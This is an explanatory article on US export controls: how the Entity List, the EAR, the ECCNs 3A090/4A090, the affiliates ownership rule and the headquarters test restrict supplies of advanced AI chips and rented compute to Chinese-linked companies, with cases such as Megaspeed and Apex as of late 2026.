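# The US Entity List and limits on supplying large-scale computing power to restricted companies

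## What US export rules control, and whom they bind

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign companies, institutions and individuals that may not receive certain American goods, software or technology without a government licence. The department designed it for things that are shipped. Computing power, or "compute", is hard to control this way because a company that cannot buy an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent time on one in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of such chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, chiefly China. Both the list and the new rule belong to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and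 take their terms from the trade in physical goods.

### The regulations and the bureau

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Lawyers often call them the "dual-use" rules, after goods with both civilian and military uses. Under section 730.3, reprinted on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, they also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the State Department's arms regulations.

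The rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as a matter of national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the regulations, decides licence applications and pursues violations. When companies complained that it had consulted too little before issuing its first large package of AI chip controls in October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that the Act lets it impose controls without first publishing a proposal. For urgent matters it uses an "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately, and collects comments afterwards. The 2022 controls and the rule of November 2026 both take this form. The BIS press release for the 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits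 the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS did not write it alone and may not have written any of it.

### One server and its two owners

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control an item only if it is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Section 734.3 sets out several ways an item can qualify. Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods that are only passing through, so the regulations cover a server full of AI chips leaving a Texas factory for a data centre in Malaysia. Items of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they go. A foreign-made item is covered if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, and for some items any amount is enough. The "foreign direct product" rules also cover certain foreign-made items produced with particular American technology or software,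 or in a plant that depends on it.

The direct product rules matter a great deal for AI chips because foundries in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the direct product rule for advanced computing still applies to destinations worldwide. Even if a Taiwanese factory had assembled the server from such chips and it had never entered the United States, it would very likely be subject to the EAR. Items that other agencies exclusively control, such as weapons and nuclear reactor equipment, are not subject to the EAR, and published information and software are generally exempt.

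The shipment from Texas to Malaysia is an export. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.13* defines exports to include "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". If the shipment stops in Singapore on the way, the law still treats it as an export to Malaysia. Sending a controlled file abroad is also an export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague there, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country of citizenship or permanent residence, even though nothing has left the United States.

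Two years later the Malaysian company sells the server. If the buyer is in Thailand, the sale leads to a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If the buyer is also in Malaysia, the sale leads to an in-country transfer, which the bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Because a change in end use is enough, the first owner could also make an in-country transfer by keeping the server where it is and using it for something else.

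US export controls stay with an item when it is resold, and whoever exports, reexports or transfers it must get any licence required, even if no one involved is American. A Malaysian company selling to another company in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence. A separate part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) does bind people by nationality, by restricting specific activities of "US persons", but most of the rules that concern chips apply to the chip itself.

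### Why a licence may be necessary

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, how it will be used, and who will receive it.

To check whether an item needs a licence for a particular destination, an exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers sensitive. Each entry gives the reasons the item is controlled. The exporter then looks up those reasons in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738—Commerce Country Chart*, a grid with countries down the side and reasons such as missile technology, national security and regional stability across the top. A mark where the country and reason meet means that the item needs a licence for that country, unless an exception applies. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are labelled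 EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

Advanced AI chips have their own destination rules, which apply to groups of countries. Malaysia was not in any of the relevant groups, but the November 2026 rule added it by name, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in all five, meaning that goods end up with someone other than the declared recipient. The licence requirement does not apply when the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports. The server could therefore go to an American cloud company's site in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one if that company then sold it to a local firm, because the requirement also covers transfers within the country.

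Part 744 of the EAR covers uses that can require a licence even when the item could otherwise go to that country without one. The contents list in CustomsMobile's *Part 744—Control Policy* includes nuclear work, missiles, chemical weapons, military intelligence, supercomputers and the making of advanced chips. These use-based controls generally depend on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter gains little by not asking. The new rule on data centres is this kind of control and applies when someone supplies chips knowing that they will go into a data centre serving the companies it covers.

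The Entity List sets licence requirements for supplying named recipients. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*, these requirements are "independent of, and in addition to" all others. Many entries cover "all items subject to the EAR". An American firm that wants to sell a desk to a company with such an entry must apply for a licence, even though the desk is classified as EAR99 and could be sold to other buyers in the same city without one.

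All of these can apply to a single shipment. The exporter files only one application, but BIS reviews it under every policy that applies and denies it if any one of them requires denial.

### Reading 3A090 and 4A090

Every entry on the control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment and components; software entries use D and technology entries use E. 3A090 covers advanced chips, distinguished from ordinary ones mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside them. 4A090 belongs to category 4, computers, and covers computers that contain the advanced chips. A chip shipped on its own is therefore classified under 3A090, and a finished server containing it, in the simplest case, under 4A090.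 The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added 4E091, a technology entry for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). BIS never enforced the rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and has now formally withdrawn it.

Many servers also encrypt data, so they can also fall under the separate entries for encryption equipment in category 5. The 2022 controls handled such overlaps with a catch-all phrase covering any other listed item that met the same performance limits. In 2023, BIS replaced the phrase with new paragraphs, all ending in .z, in nine other entries. For example, 5A002.z covers encryption equipment that is also subject to the AI chip controls. One commenter had told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rules. BIS disagreed but rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculations.

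The November 2026 rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". President Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the order leaves existing regulations unchanged and that, for now, SI includes the same statutory definition that AI had. "SI semiconductors" therefore means AI chips, and the term does not indicate how capable a model is. Older parts of the EAR still use "Artificial Intelligence".

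### Country Group D:5

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and group D holds those that cause the United States some concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* divides group D into five columns. The last, D:5, contains the countries under a US arms embargo, which the bureau takes from the State Department's list. Russia and Venezuela are marked in all five columns. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is also in D:5. Macau is listed separately and is not in D:5, so the chip rules repeatedly refer to "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

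Country Group D:5 began as a list of destinations, but the chip rules also use it to classify companies by where they are based. Even before November 2026, anyone sending an advanced AI chip to a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, needed a licence, wherever in the world the chip was going. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia was therefore already covered by a requirement that did not apply to locally owned companies there. Such requirements fall between controls on destinations and controls on recipients, because they apply to particular companies without BIS having to name them.

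### Licences, exceptions and review policies

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions attached. A licence exception, under *Part 740* of the EAR, lets an exporter ship "under stated conditions" something that would otherwise need a licence, without applying for one. Exporters can't use these exceptions to supply a listed company unless that company's entry on the Entity List allows it.

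When an exporter has to apply for a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, the standard by which BIS judges the application. Under a "presumption of denial," BIS refuses by default, and the applicant has to give it a reason to approve. A "presumption of approval" is the reverse. Under "case by case" review, BIS is supposed to weigh the facts of each application without leaning either way at the start.

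A change in how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications can matter as much as a change in who needs a licence. In October 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for advanced chips going to Macau and D:5 countries. For other destinations it adopted a presumption of approval, unless the recipient company had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but their chances of getting one had changed. Applications under the new data-centre control also get case-by-case review, so that control is not a flat ban.

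### Who is who when somebody rents compute

A customer who rents computing power by remote access uses the chips over the internet and never takes delivery of them. Suppose a property company in Malaysia puts up a building and supplies it with power and cooling. A leasing firm owns the servers inside. A cloud company installs the software, keeps the machines connected, assigns them to customers and sends the bills. The customer, perhaps an AI developer in Shanghai, logs in, uploads a program and some data, runs the program for an hour or for three months, and downloads the result. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the November 2026 rule was issued out of concern that foreign adversaries were running workloads (computing jobs) in this way on chips in other countries.

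The owner of the chips, the operator of the data centre and the user may be three different companies in three different countries, but often one company fills more than one of these roles. The largest cloud companies own the building and the chips and write the software that divides the chips among users, and some AI developers run data centres only for themselves. The company that rents out the computing power, whether a cloud company or the data centre's operator, is usually called the "provider". BIS long held that renting out computing power in this way was not an export.

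The contract may also not show every party involved. A reseller may buy capacity in bulk and sell it in smaller amounts, or a subsidiary may sign for a parent that does the actual work. The operator's customer is then not the company whose program runs on the chips. The November 2026 rule is written to address such arrangements, covering "direct or indirect access" and compute provided "to or for" a company.

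## How a company is put on the Entity List, and what follows

The Entity List restricts exports to the entities it names. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might pass goods on to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. By September 2025 it covered more than 3,400 entities, according to the risk-data company Kharon. Most of the AI companies on it are there under section 744.11 of the EAR. BIS's *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008), the rule that created the section, explains that some worrying buyers fitted none of the existing grounds for listing, and that the bureau had been dealing with them through one-off orders elsewhere in the regulations.

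### The test in section 744.11

The regulation, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests before they list it. They can also list anyone acting on such a party's behalf. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in 2024 BIS moved against Pakistani companies that it described as fronts or purchasing agents for the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, which has been on the list since 2014.

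Reasonable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and because a significant risk is enough, BIS can list a company for something it has not done. The conduct need not be illegal either. When BIS proposed the section in 2007, commenters asked it to protect companies that obey their own countries' laws. BIS refused, saying that the rule exists to protect American interests, and added that a company's conduct could justify a listing even if it broke no US law and involved no goods under US control.

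The section gives five examples of activities that count. One is supporting people who commit terrorist acts. Another is increasing the military strength, or the ability to support terrorism, of a government that the State Department has designated as a sponsor of terrorism. A third is making, moving or servicing conventional weapons in ways that harm US interests, or supplying the parts or money for this. A fourth is obstructing an end-use check, in which officials try to confirm who has the goods and what they are doing with them. The fifth is conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, where officials think reviewing shipments beforehand would help prevent violations.

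BIS usually lists Chinese AI companies for supporting China's military modernisation, which the five examples do not mention. The example about foreign armed forces covers only countries that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism, and BIS noted in 2008 that China had never been designated. But the examples are only illustrations, so BIS can rely on the general test.

A company can also qualify for listing through no fault of its own if its government persistently keeps American officials from carrying out checks, because BIS may then treat the company as a significant risk. BIS cannot list US persons, so it can list the foreign customers of an American cloud company but not the American company itself.

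### Who decides

The End-User Review Committee decides whom to list. Commerce chairs it, and its other members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these agencies can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal unless all the members agree to wait.

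Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one, so a single agency can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed. But an agency that disagrees with the outcome of a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President.

A listed company can ask to be removed by writing to the committee's chair with its reasons. The agencies vote on the request under the same timetable, and the company receives a written answer. It can't use the appeal procedure that the EAR provide for other BIS decisions. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk.

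BIS also removes entities from the list, though removals are rare compared with additions. In November 2025, it removed one Chinese entity and six aliases of another after reviewing additional information, according to its *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025). The figures in the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) add up to 143 additions between March and October 2025.

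### Reading an entry

On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company that had been a major customer of the chip designer Nvidia. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether advanced chips reached China through the company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes the entry, which is fairly typical.

BIS arranges the list by country, so this entry appears under Singapore, and the company's Thai affiliate has a separate entry under Thailand. The next column gives the name and any aliases, here "7Road International", with the addresses BIS knows of. Aliases matter because exporters screen their customers largely by matching names. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) describes the case of Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying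 to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to amend the entry each time.

Megaspeed's licence requirement is "for all items subject to the EAR", the broadest available, though the committee can choose a narrower one. BIS reviews applications to supply the company under a presumption of denial, which is the usual policy but not the only one. For the 13th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, for example, BIS has a flat policy of denial for everything except ordinary food and medicine, which it considers case by case.

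The last column cites the issue of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, in which BIS announced the listing. The reason for a listing appears in that announcement because the entry itself doesn't include it. For Megaspeed and the six companies listed with it, BIS cited a significant risk that they were, or would become, involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses, but it did not identify any diverted chips.

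Some entries list an address without a company name. Since 2024 BIS has been able to list addresses where it sees a high risk of diversion. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a BIS rule issued that October, added three addresses and 26 entities. Once an address is listed, exporters need a licence to supply any company that uses it. This helps against shell companies, which can quickly change their names while keeping the same registered office, but it also restricts supplies to honest businesses registered there. BIS can remove an address if, for instance, the people who run it start screening their clients properly.

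### What a listing does to a sale

An exporter needs a licence when the listed company is the buyer, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. Suppose a distributor in Jakarta buys a server, a freight forwarder in Singapore handles it on the way, a data-centre company in Johor takes delivery, and an engineering firm there uses it. If any one of them is on the list with a licence requirement that covers the server, the sale needs a licence, even if the other three are not listed.

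The regulations define the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. It is unclear whether a customer who only logs in to a server from another country receives anything, and this causes much of the difficulty in applying the rules to rented computing.

A listing restricts what others may supply to the company. It is not a criminal conviction or a ban on all business with the company, as Prokerala's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) noted in Megaspeed's case. Buying from a listed company, for example, is generally still legal. According to BIS, one of the few licence exceptions that still apply after a listing lets exporters send certain items to listed parties in India and Pakistan to keep passenger aircraft safe.

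Listings take effect quickly. Megaspeed's took effect when BIS filed the rule for public inspection, two days before formal publication. BIS commonly makes an allowance for goods already on their way. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that, for one set of changes, shipments aboard a carrier on 27 February could go ahead under the old rules as long as they left before 28 March.

### The footnotes on foreign-made goods

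A licence requirement for "all items subject to the EAR" might not cover a product that a foreign factory makes with American tools, unless one of the foreign direct product rules applies to it. BIS has written several of these rules for particular groups of listed companies. A footnote number in the licence requirement column shows which companies they apply to.

Footnote 1 marks Huawei and its affiliates. Since 2020 it has extended the licence requirement to foreign-made goods produced directly from certain US technology or software, or made in a plant whose major components were. In June 2026 BIS penalised the German company Bosch under this rule because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and automotive software although Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. The goods were made in Germany, but in plants whose major components were products of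 US technology or software. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS attributed the violations partly to a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with the new rule.

Exporters that meet the conditions may still use the ordinary licence exceptions for foreign-made goods covered by the Huawei footnote. BIS reviews licence applications case by case when the goods can support telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

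Footnote 4 is aimed at supercomputing and AI chips. BIS widened the rule behind it in October 2022 and two months later applied it to Cambricon, a Chinese company that designs AI chips and has other companies make them. A foreign foundry that uses American tools to make chips to Cambricon's design needs a US licence to send them to Cambricon, and BIS refuses such licences by default. For a chip designer without a factory, this can do more damage than losing access to American products.

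BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created Footnote 5 to keep foreign-made chip-making equipment from companies that could help China produce advanced chips. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), published at the same time, added 140 entities, some of them with the new footnote. Most of the Footnote 5 requirements do not apply to shipments by equipment makers based in certain allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

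Footnote 3 covers companies that BIS regards as Russian or Belarusian military end users, even if they are located elsewhere. The Chinese 13th Research Institute has this footnote because BIS found that it kept contracting to supply Russian parties after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### How BIS has used the list on computing companies

Most of the computing companies on the list are there because of military links. PubK reported that in April 2021 BIS listed seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the processor designer Phytium, for supporting China's military, its modernisation or its weapons programmes.

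BIS added a larger group of 36 entities in December 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). It described 21 of them as major organisations in AI chip research, manufacturing and sales, and accused them of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation. It also said that they belonged to, or had close ties with, government organisations that support the Chinese military. All 21 received footnote 4, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and ten Cambricon companies.

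BIS named ten Cambricon companies because a listing covered only the companies it named. That is still the case for now, because a rule extending listings to companies at least half owned by listed companies is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Feds Extend Export Ban*.

In the same announcement, BIS listed the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies on risk alone. It cited information that the company might divert goods to Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, both already on the list, but made no finding that it had done so.

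In April 2024 BIS listed four Chinese suppliers for seeking AI chips for China's military, the South China Morning Post reported. In January 2025 it listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models that now calls itself Z.ai, and several related companies. Two months later it added 80 organisations from China and elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reported that twelve of them had a role in AI and supercomputing for China's military, and highlighted six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. BIS had listed the parent company in 2023, but its subsidiaries could keep buying until BIS listed them too.

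Koren and Spicher calculate that BIS added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. After October 2025, it added none for at least eight months, the longest gap since 2008. The pause followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, after which the Commerce Department suspended export control actions affecting China. Koren and Spicher argue that a list that stops growing loses its value, because the networks that buy restricted goods keep finding new intermediaries. The Tenco case and the history of Inspur support their argument.

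The seven companies that BIS listed in November 2026 are all in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Six are Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata and related companies. The seventh is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company ultimately owned by Alibaba. Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, found corporate records linking the two groups, which show that a Megaspeed subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations under a contract.

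### Which large AI developers are on the list

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

Z.ai is on the Entity List under the name Zhipu. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex is also listed, but BIS has not listed Alibaba itself or its cloud business. BIS does not appear to have listed Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun either.

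The interagency committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held back the additions to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The committee's rules set a deadline for the vote and treat the decision as clearance to publish, but they set no date by which BIS must publish it, which leaves room for such a delay. DeepSeek still appeared to be off the list in early December 2026.

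Several older AI companies are on the Entity List. In 2019, BIS added Huawei, which develops both AI models and chips. That same year, it added the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the image-recognition company SenseTime over surveillance in Xinjiang.

Exporters already need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a developer based in China, even at its sites in other countries. A listing extends the licence requirement to everything else subject to the EAR. It can also make a chip licence harder to get, because a presumption of denial in the developer's entry would apply on top of the case-by-case review that certain AI chips for China now get. A listing of DeepSeek would therefore matter most for the chips that the US government has recently become more willing to let exporters sell.

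### Other American lists

News reports call several different lists a "blacklist", and they have different effects.

- The Military End-User List names companies that BIS regards as military users. The same committee runs it, but one section of the EAR fixes the licence requirements for everybody on it, so they do not vary from entry to entry.
- The Unverified List names parties whose good faith BIS has been unable to confirm through a check. Exporters face extra paperwork and lose licence exceptions, but the listing does not itself create a licence requirement.
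- The Treasury's main sanctions list freezes property and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with those named, while the Entity List deals only with the supply of items.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the car maker BYD in June 2026, which keeps them from getting US defence contracts. Morrison Foerster (2026) explain that the list does not itself prohibit exports to them.

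### Listing without notice

A company usually learns that it is on the Entity List when the listing is made public. As with other controls under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS does not have to warn the company first, show it the evidence or hear its side.

A listed company can get little help from the courts. The Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies, so the company can argue only that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS listed in 2020 over forced labour, made the second argument, but in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing while the case went on.

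Most of the objections date back to the creation of section 744.11. Commenters on the 2007 proposal called the criteria too broad. One, who had worked on licence applications in government, said that much of the intelligence behind such decisions was poor or out of date. He or she proposed that the committee use only reports less than two years old that the Director of National Intelligence had certified. BIS answered that such limits might shut out reliable information, and that nobody could describe in advance every act that might harm US interests. It cited as safeguards the need for specific facts, the range of agencies on the committee and their right to escalate a dispute. These safeguards all operate inside the government. A company can only write to the committee that listed it, whereas an agency that thinks a listing is mistaken can take the matter as far as the President.

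China's foreign ministry has a broader objection. Its spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies (Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). The handling of DeepSeek gives this some support. If more than 100 companies are dangerous enough to list, it is odd that listing them can wait for a better moment in trade talks. Section 744.11 allows BIS to act for reasons of foreign policy as well as security, so using the list as a bargaining tool may well be lawful. But this use makes a company's absence from the list weaker evidence that the government considers it safe.

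Giving no warning seems justified, because a company that knew it was about to be listed could stockpile the goods it would lose access to, and a few weeks is long enough to ship a great many chips. Once the company is listed, that reason no longer applies. The main reason to withhold the facts behind the listing is then to protect intelligence sources, which is a serious concern only in some cases. A company that doesn't know what it is accused of will also find it hard to show that it has stopped.

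Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and has promised to "seek all legal avenues". It says Apex has never diverted chips subject to US restrictions. Even if that is true, it would not by itself make the listing unlawful, because BIS relied on a significant risk of diversion and did not have to show that any had taken place.

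## Which companies count as restricted: name, ownership and headquarters

BIS's listing of Apex does not extend to Alibaba, its ultimate owner, because the Entity List still covers only the companies it names. BIS has also tried an ownership test, under which a company counts as listed if listed companies own at least half of it. For advanced chips, it uses a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based. The same customer is often restricted under one test but not another, so anyone writing a limit on compute for restricted companies has to choose among the tests or combine them.

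### Companies named on the list

Until September 2025 BIS applied what it called a "legally distinct" standard, and it now does so again. A listing covers the named company and any part of it that is not a separate legal entity, such as a branch or an operating division. It does not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, even if the listed company owns every share. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), reissued in November 2025, also exclude sister companies. They exclude the listed company's parent unless the entry states otherwise.

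An exporter still can't use an unlisted company to supply a listed one. A company that acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed company is probably breaking other parts of the EAR, whether or not the two are related. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, sold about $45 million of goods and technology to Central South CAD Center. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, that name was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the list. The two shared staff, and some of the equipment was on the university's campus. BIS fined Cadence $95 million in July 2025. The parent's listing alone would not have barred Cadence from selling to a genuine subsidiary that was buying for its own use.

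BIS has given two different answers on whether a listing covers a company's branches abroad. In 2025 it wrote that, under the old standard, the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company fell outside the listing unless BIS had listed the office too or the exporter had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. But the reissued FAQs, which a cautious exporter would follow, treat branches as part of the listed company and apply the licence requirement to them "regardless of their location".

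Under the name test, an exporter can check a name in minutes, and each name is listed because officials had specific facts about that company. But BIS has to find and list every new subsidiary separately, and getting a listing through an interagency committee takes much longer than founding a company. Inspur's subsidiaries benefited from this delay for about two years.

### Adding up ownership

BIS tried to solve this with the "Affiliates rule", which took effect on 29 September 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register (2025) a day later. Under the rule, a listing automatically extends to any foreign company in which one or more listed companies directly or indirectly own at least 50 percent. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions rules, which many exporters already had to follow.

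Suppose a software company in Singapore wants to buy AI servers. One listed firm owns 30 percent of it, another owns 25 percent, and local investors own the rest. The rule adds the two listed firms' stakes together, and the total of 55 percent makes the Singapore company restricted, even though neither firm owns half of it alone.

If the two owners' entries on the list differ, the strictest terms apply, even if they come from the smaller owner. For example, if the 25 percent owner needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, so does the Singapore company, even if the 30 percent owner needs one only for items on the control list, with case-by-case review. Any footnote on foreign-made goods in either owner's entry also applies to the Singapore company. The law firm Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) notes that BIS also adds up stakes across lists,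 so 30 percent from a company on the Entity List and 20 percent from one on the Military End-User List would be enough to make a company restricted.

Now suppose that the two listed firms hold their shares through a holding company. It owns 55 percent of the Singapore company. The listed firms together own half of the holding company, and an unlisted investor owns the other half. The listed firms' economic interest in the Singapore company is now only

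0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5 percent.

The Singapore company is still restricted, because BIS applies the rule one level at a time. Listed firms own half of the holding company, so BIS treats it as if it were listed and counts its entire 55 percent stake. Davis Polk calls this the "light switch" principle.

If the listed firms cut their share of the holding company to 49 percent, the holding company is no longer restricted and none of its 55 percent stake in the Singapore company counts. The Singapore company can then buy under the same rules as any other unrestricted company, even though the listed firms' economic interest in it has fallen only from 27.5 percent to about 27 percent.

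The same method can miss a much larger interest. In an example from Davis Polk, listed company A owns 49 percent of B. B owns 60 percent of C, and A owns the other 40 percent of C directly. A's total interest in C is

0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 69.4 percent.

The Treasury does not treat C as restricted, because B is below the threshold and so only A's direct 40 percent stake in C counts. BIS has not expressly said it would do the same, but Davis Polk thinks this is likely because BIS said it was adopting the Treasury's rule.

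A stake of less than half does not make a company restricted, but under the rule a significant minority stake and overlapping board members are both "red flags", warning signs that the exporter must look into before shipping. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but not how much, it must find out, get a licence or use an exception that applies. Liability is strict, so an exporter violates the rule even if it did not know about a listed owner, although BIS considers what it knew when setting the penalty. The rule does not cover companies in the United States, whoever owns them.

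A company that the rule restricts can ask the End-User Review Committee to amend its owner's entry to exclude the company. The committee can agree if it finds no significant risk that the company will divert goods to its listed owner. But changing an entry requires a unanimous vote, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* notes that the committee has historically been reluctant to remove anyone.

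BIS mainly argued that listed companies could get around their listings by setting up new foreign companies, while the bureau had to keep publishing new rules to catch up. But the rule made exporters' work much harder. The government's combined screening list no longer included everyone who was restricted, and exporters had to find out for themselves who owned their customers, many of them private companies in places with poor ownership records. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, another law firm's analysis, found no answer to how much checking BIS expected when nothing about a customer seemed suspicious.

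BIS's estimates for the different parts of the rule add up to about 260 extra licence applications a year. This small total leaves out most of the burden, which comes from checking customers who turn out to be unrestricted and from sales that suppliers abandon out of caution. Squire Patton Boggs expected many suppliers to stop or delay shipments when they could not tell who owned a customer. It also said Chinese firms made up more than 70 percent of the list, so most of these lost sales would probably be to companies with Chinese owners.

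### How the ownership rule stands in December 2026

The rule was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension". Squire Patton Boggs took those words as a sign that the rule might remain a bargaining tool.

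BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), filed on 5 November, a few days before the deadline, keeps the rule on hold through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two countries. On 9 November, China's commerce ministry also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

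As of December 2026, the ownership test is not in force, and a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary is again unrestricted unless BIS has named it. In its FAQs, BIS still encourages exporters to take extra care with such subsidiaries and make sure the goods are not really for the parent. The rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again, amends the rule or withdraws it. BIS had asked the public, among other things, whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent, but it has put off considering the comments until a later rulemaking.

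An exporter that signs a two-year supply contract now has to allow for the chance that its customer will become restricted a few weeks later, even if the customer has done nothing.

### Where the company or its parent is based

BIS can control who gets advanced AI chips without using either of these tests. Since 17 November 2023, it has required licences based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

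This requirement still applies everywhere outside the United States, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May. Some exporters had been unsure, because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the EAR, and BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the new rule. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued on 17 June, adds that the requirement covers servers and other equipment containing the chips. The May guidance allows genuine data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the EAR to keep using chips they already have "until further notice".

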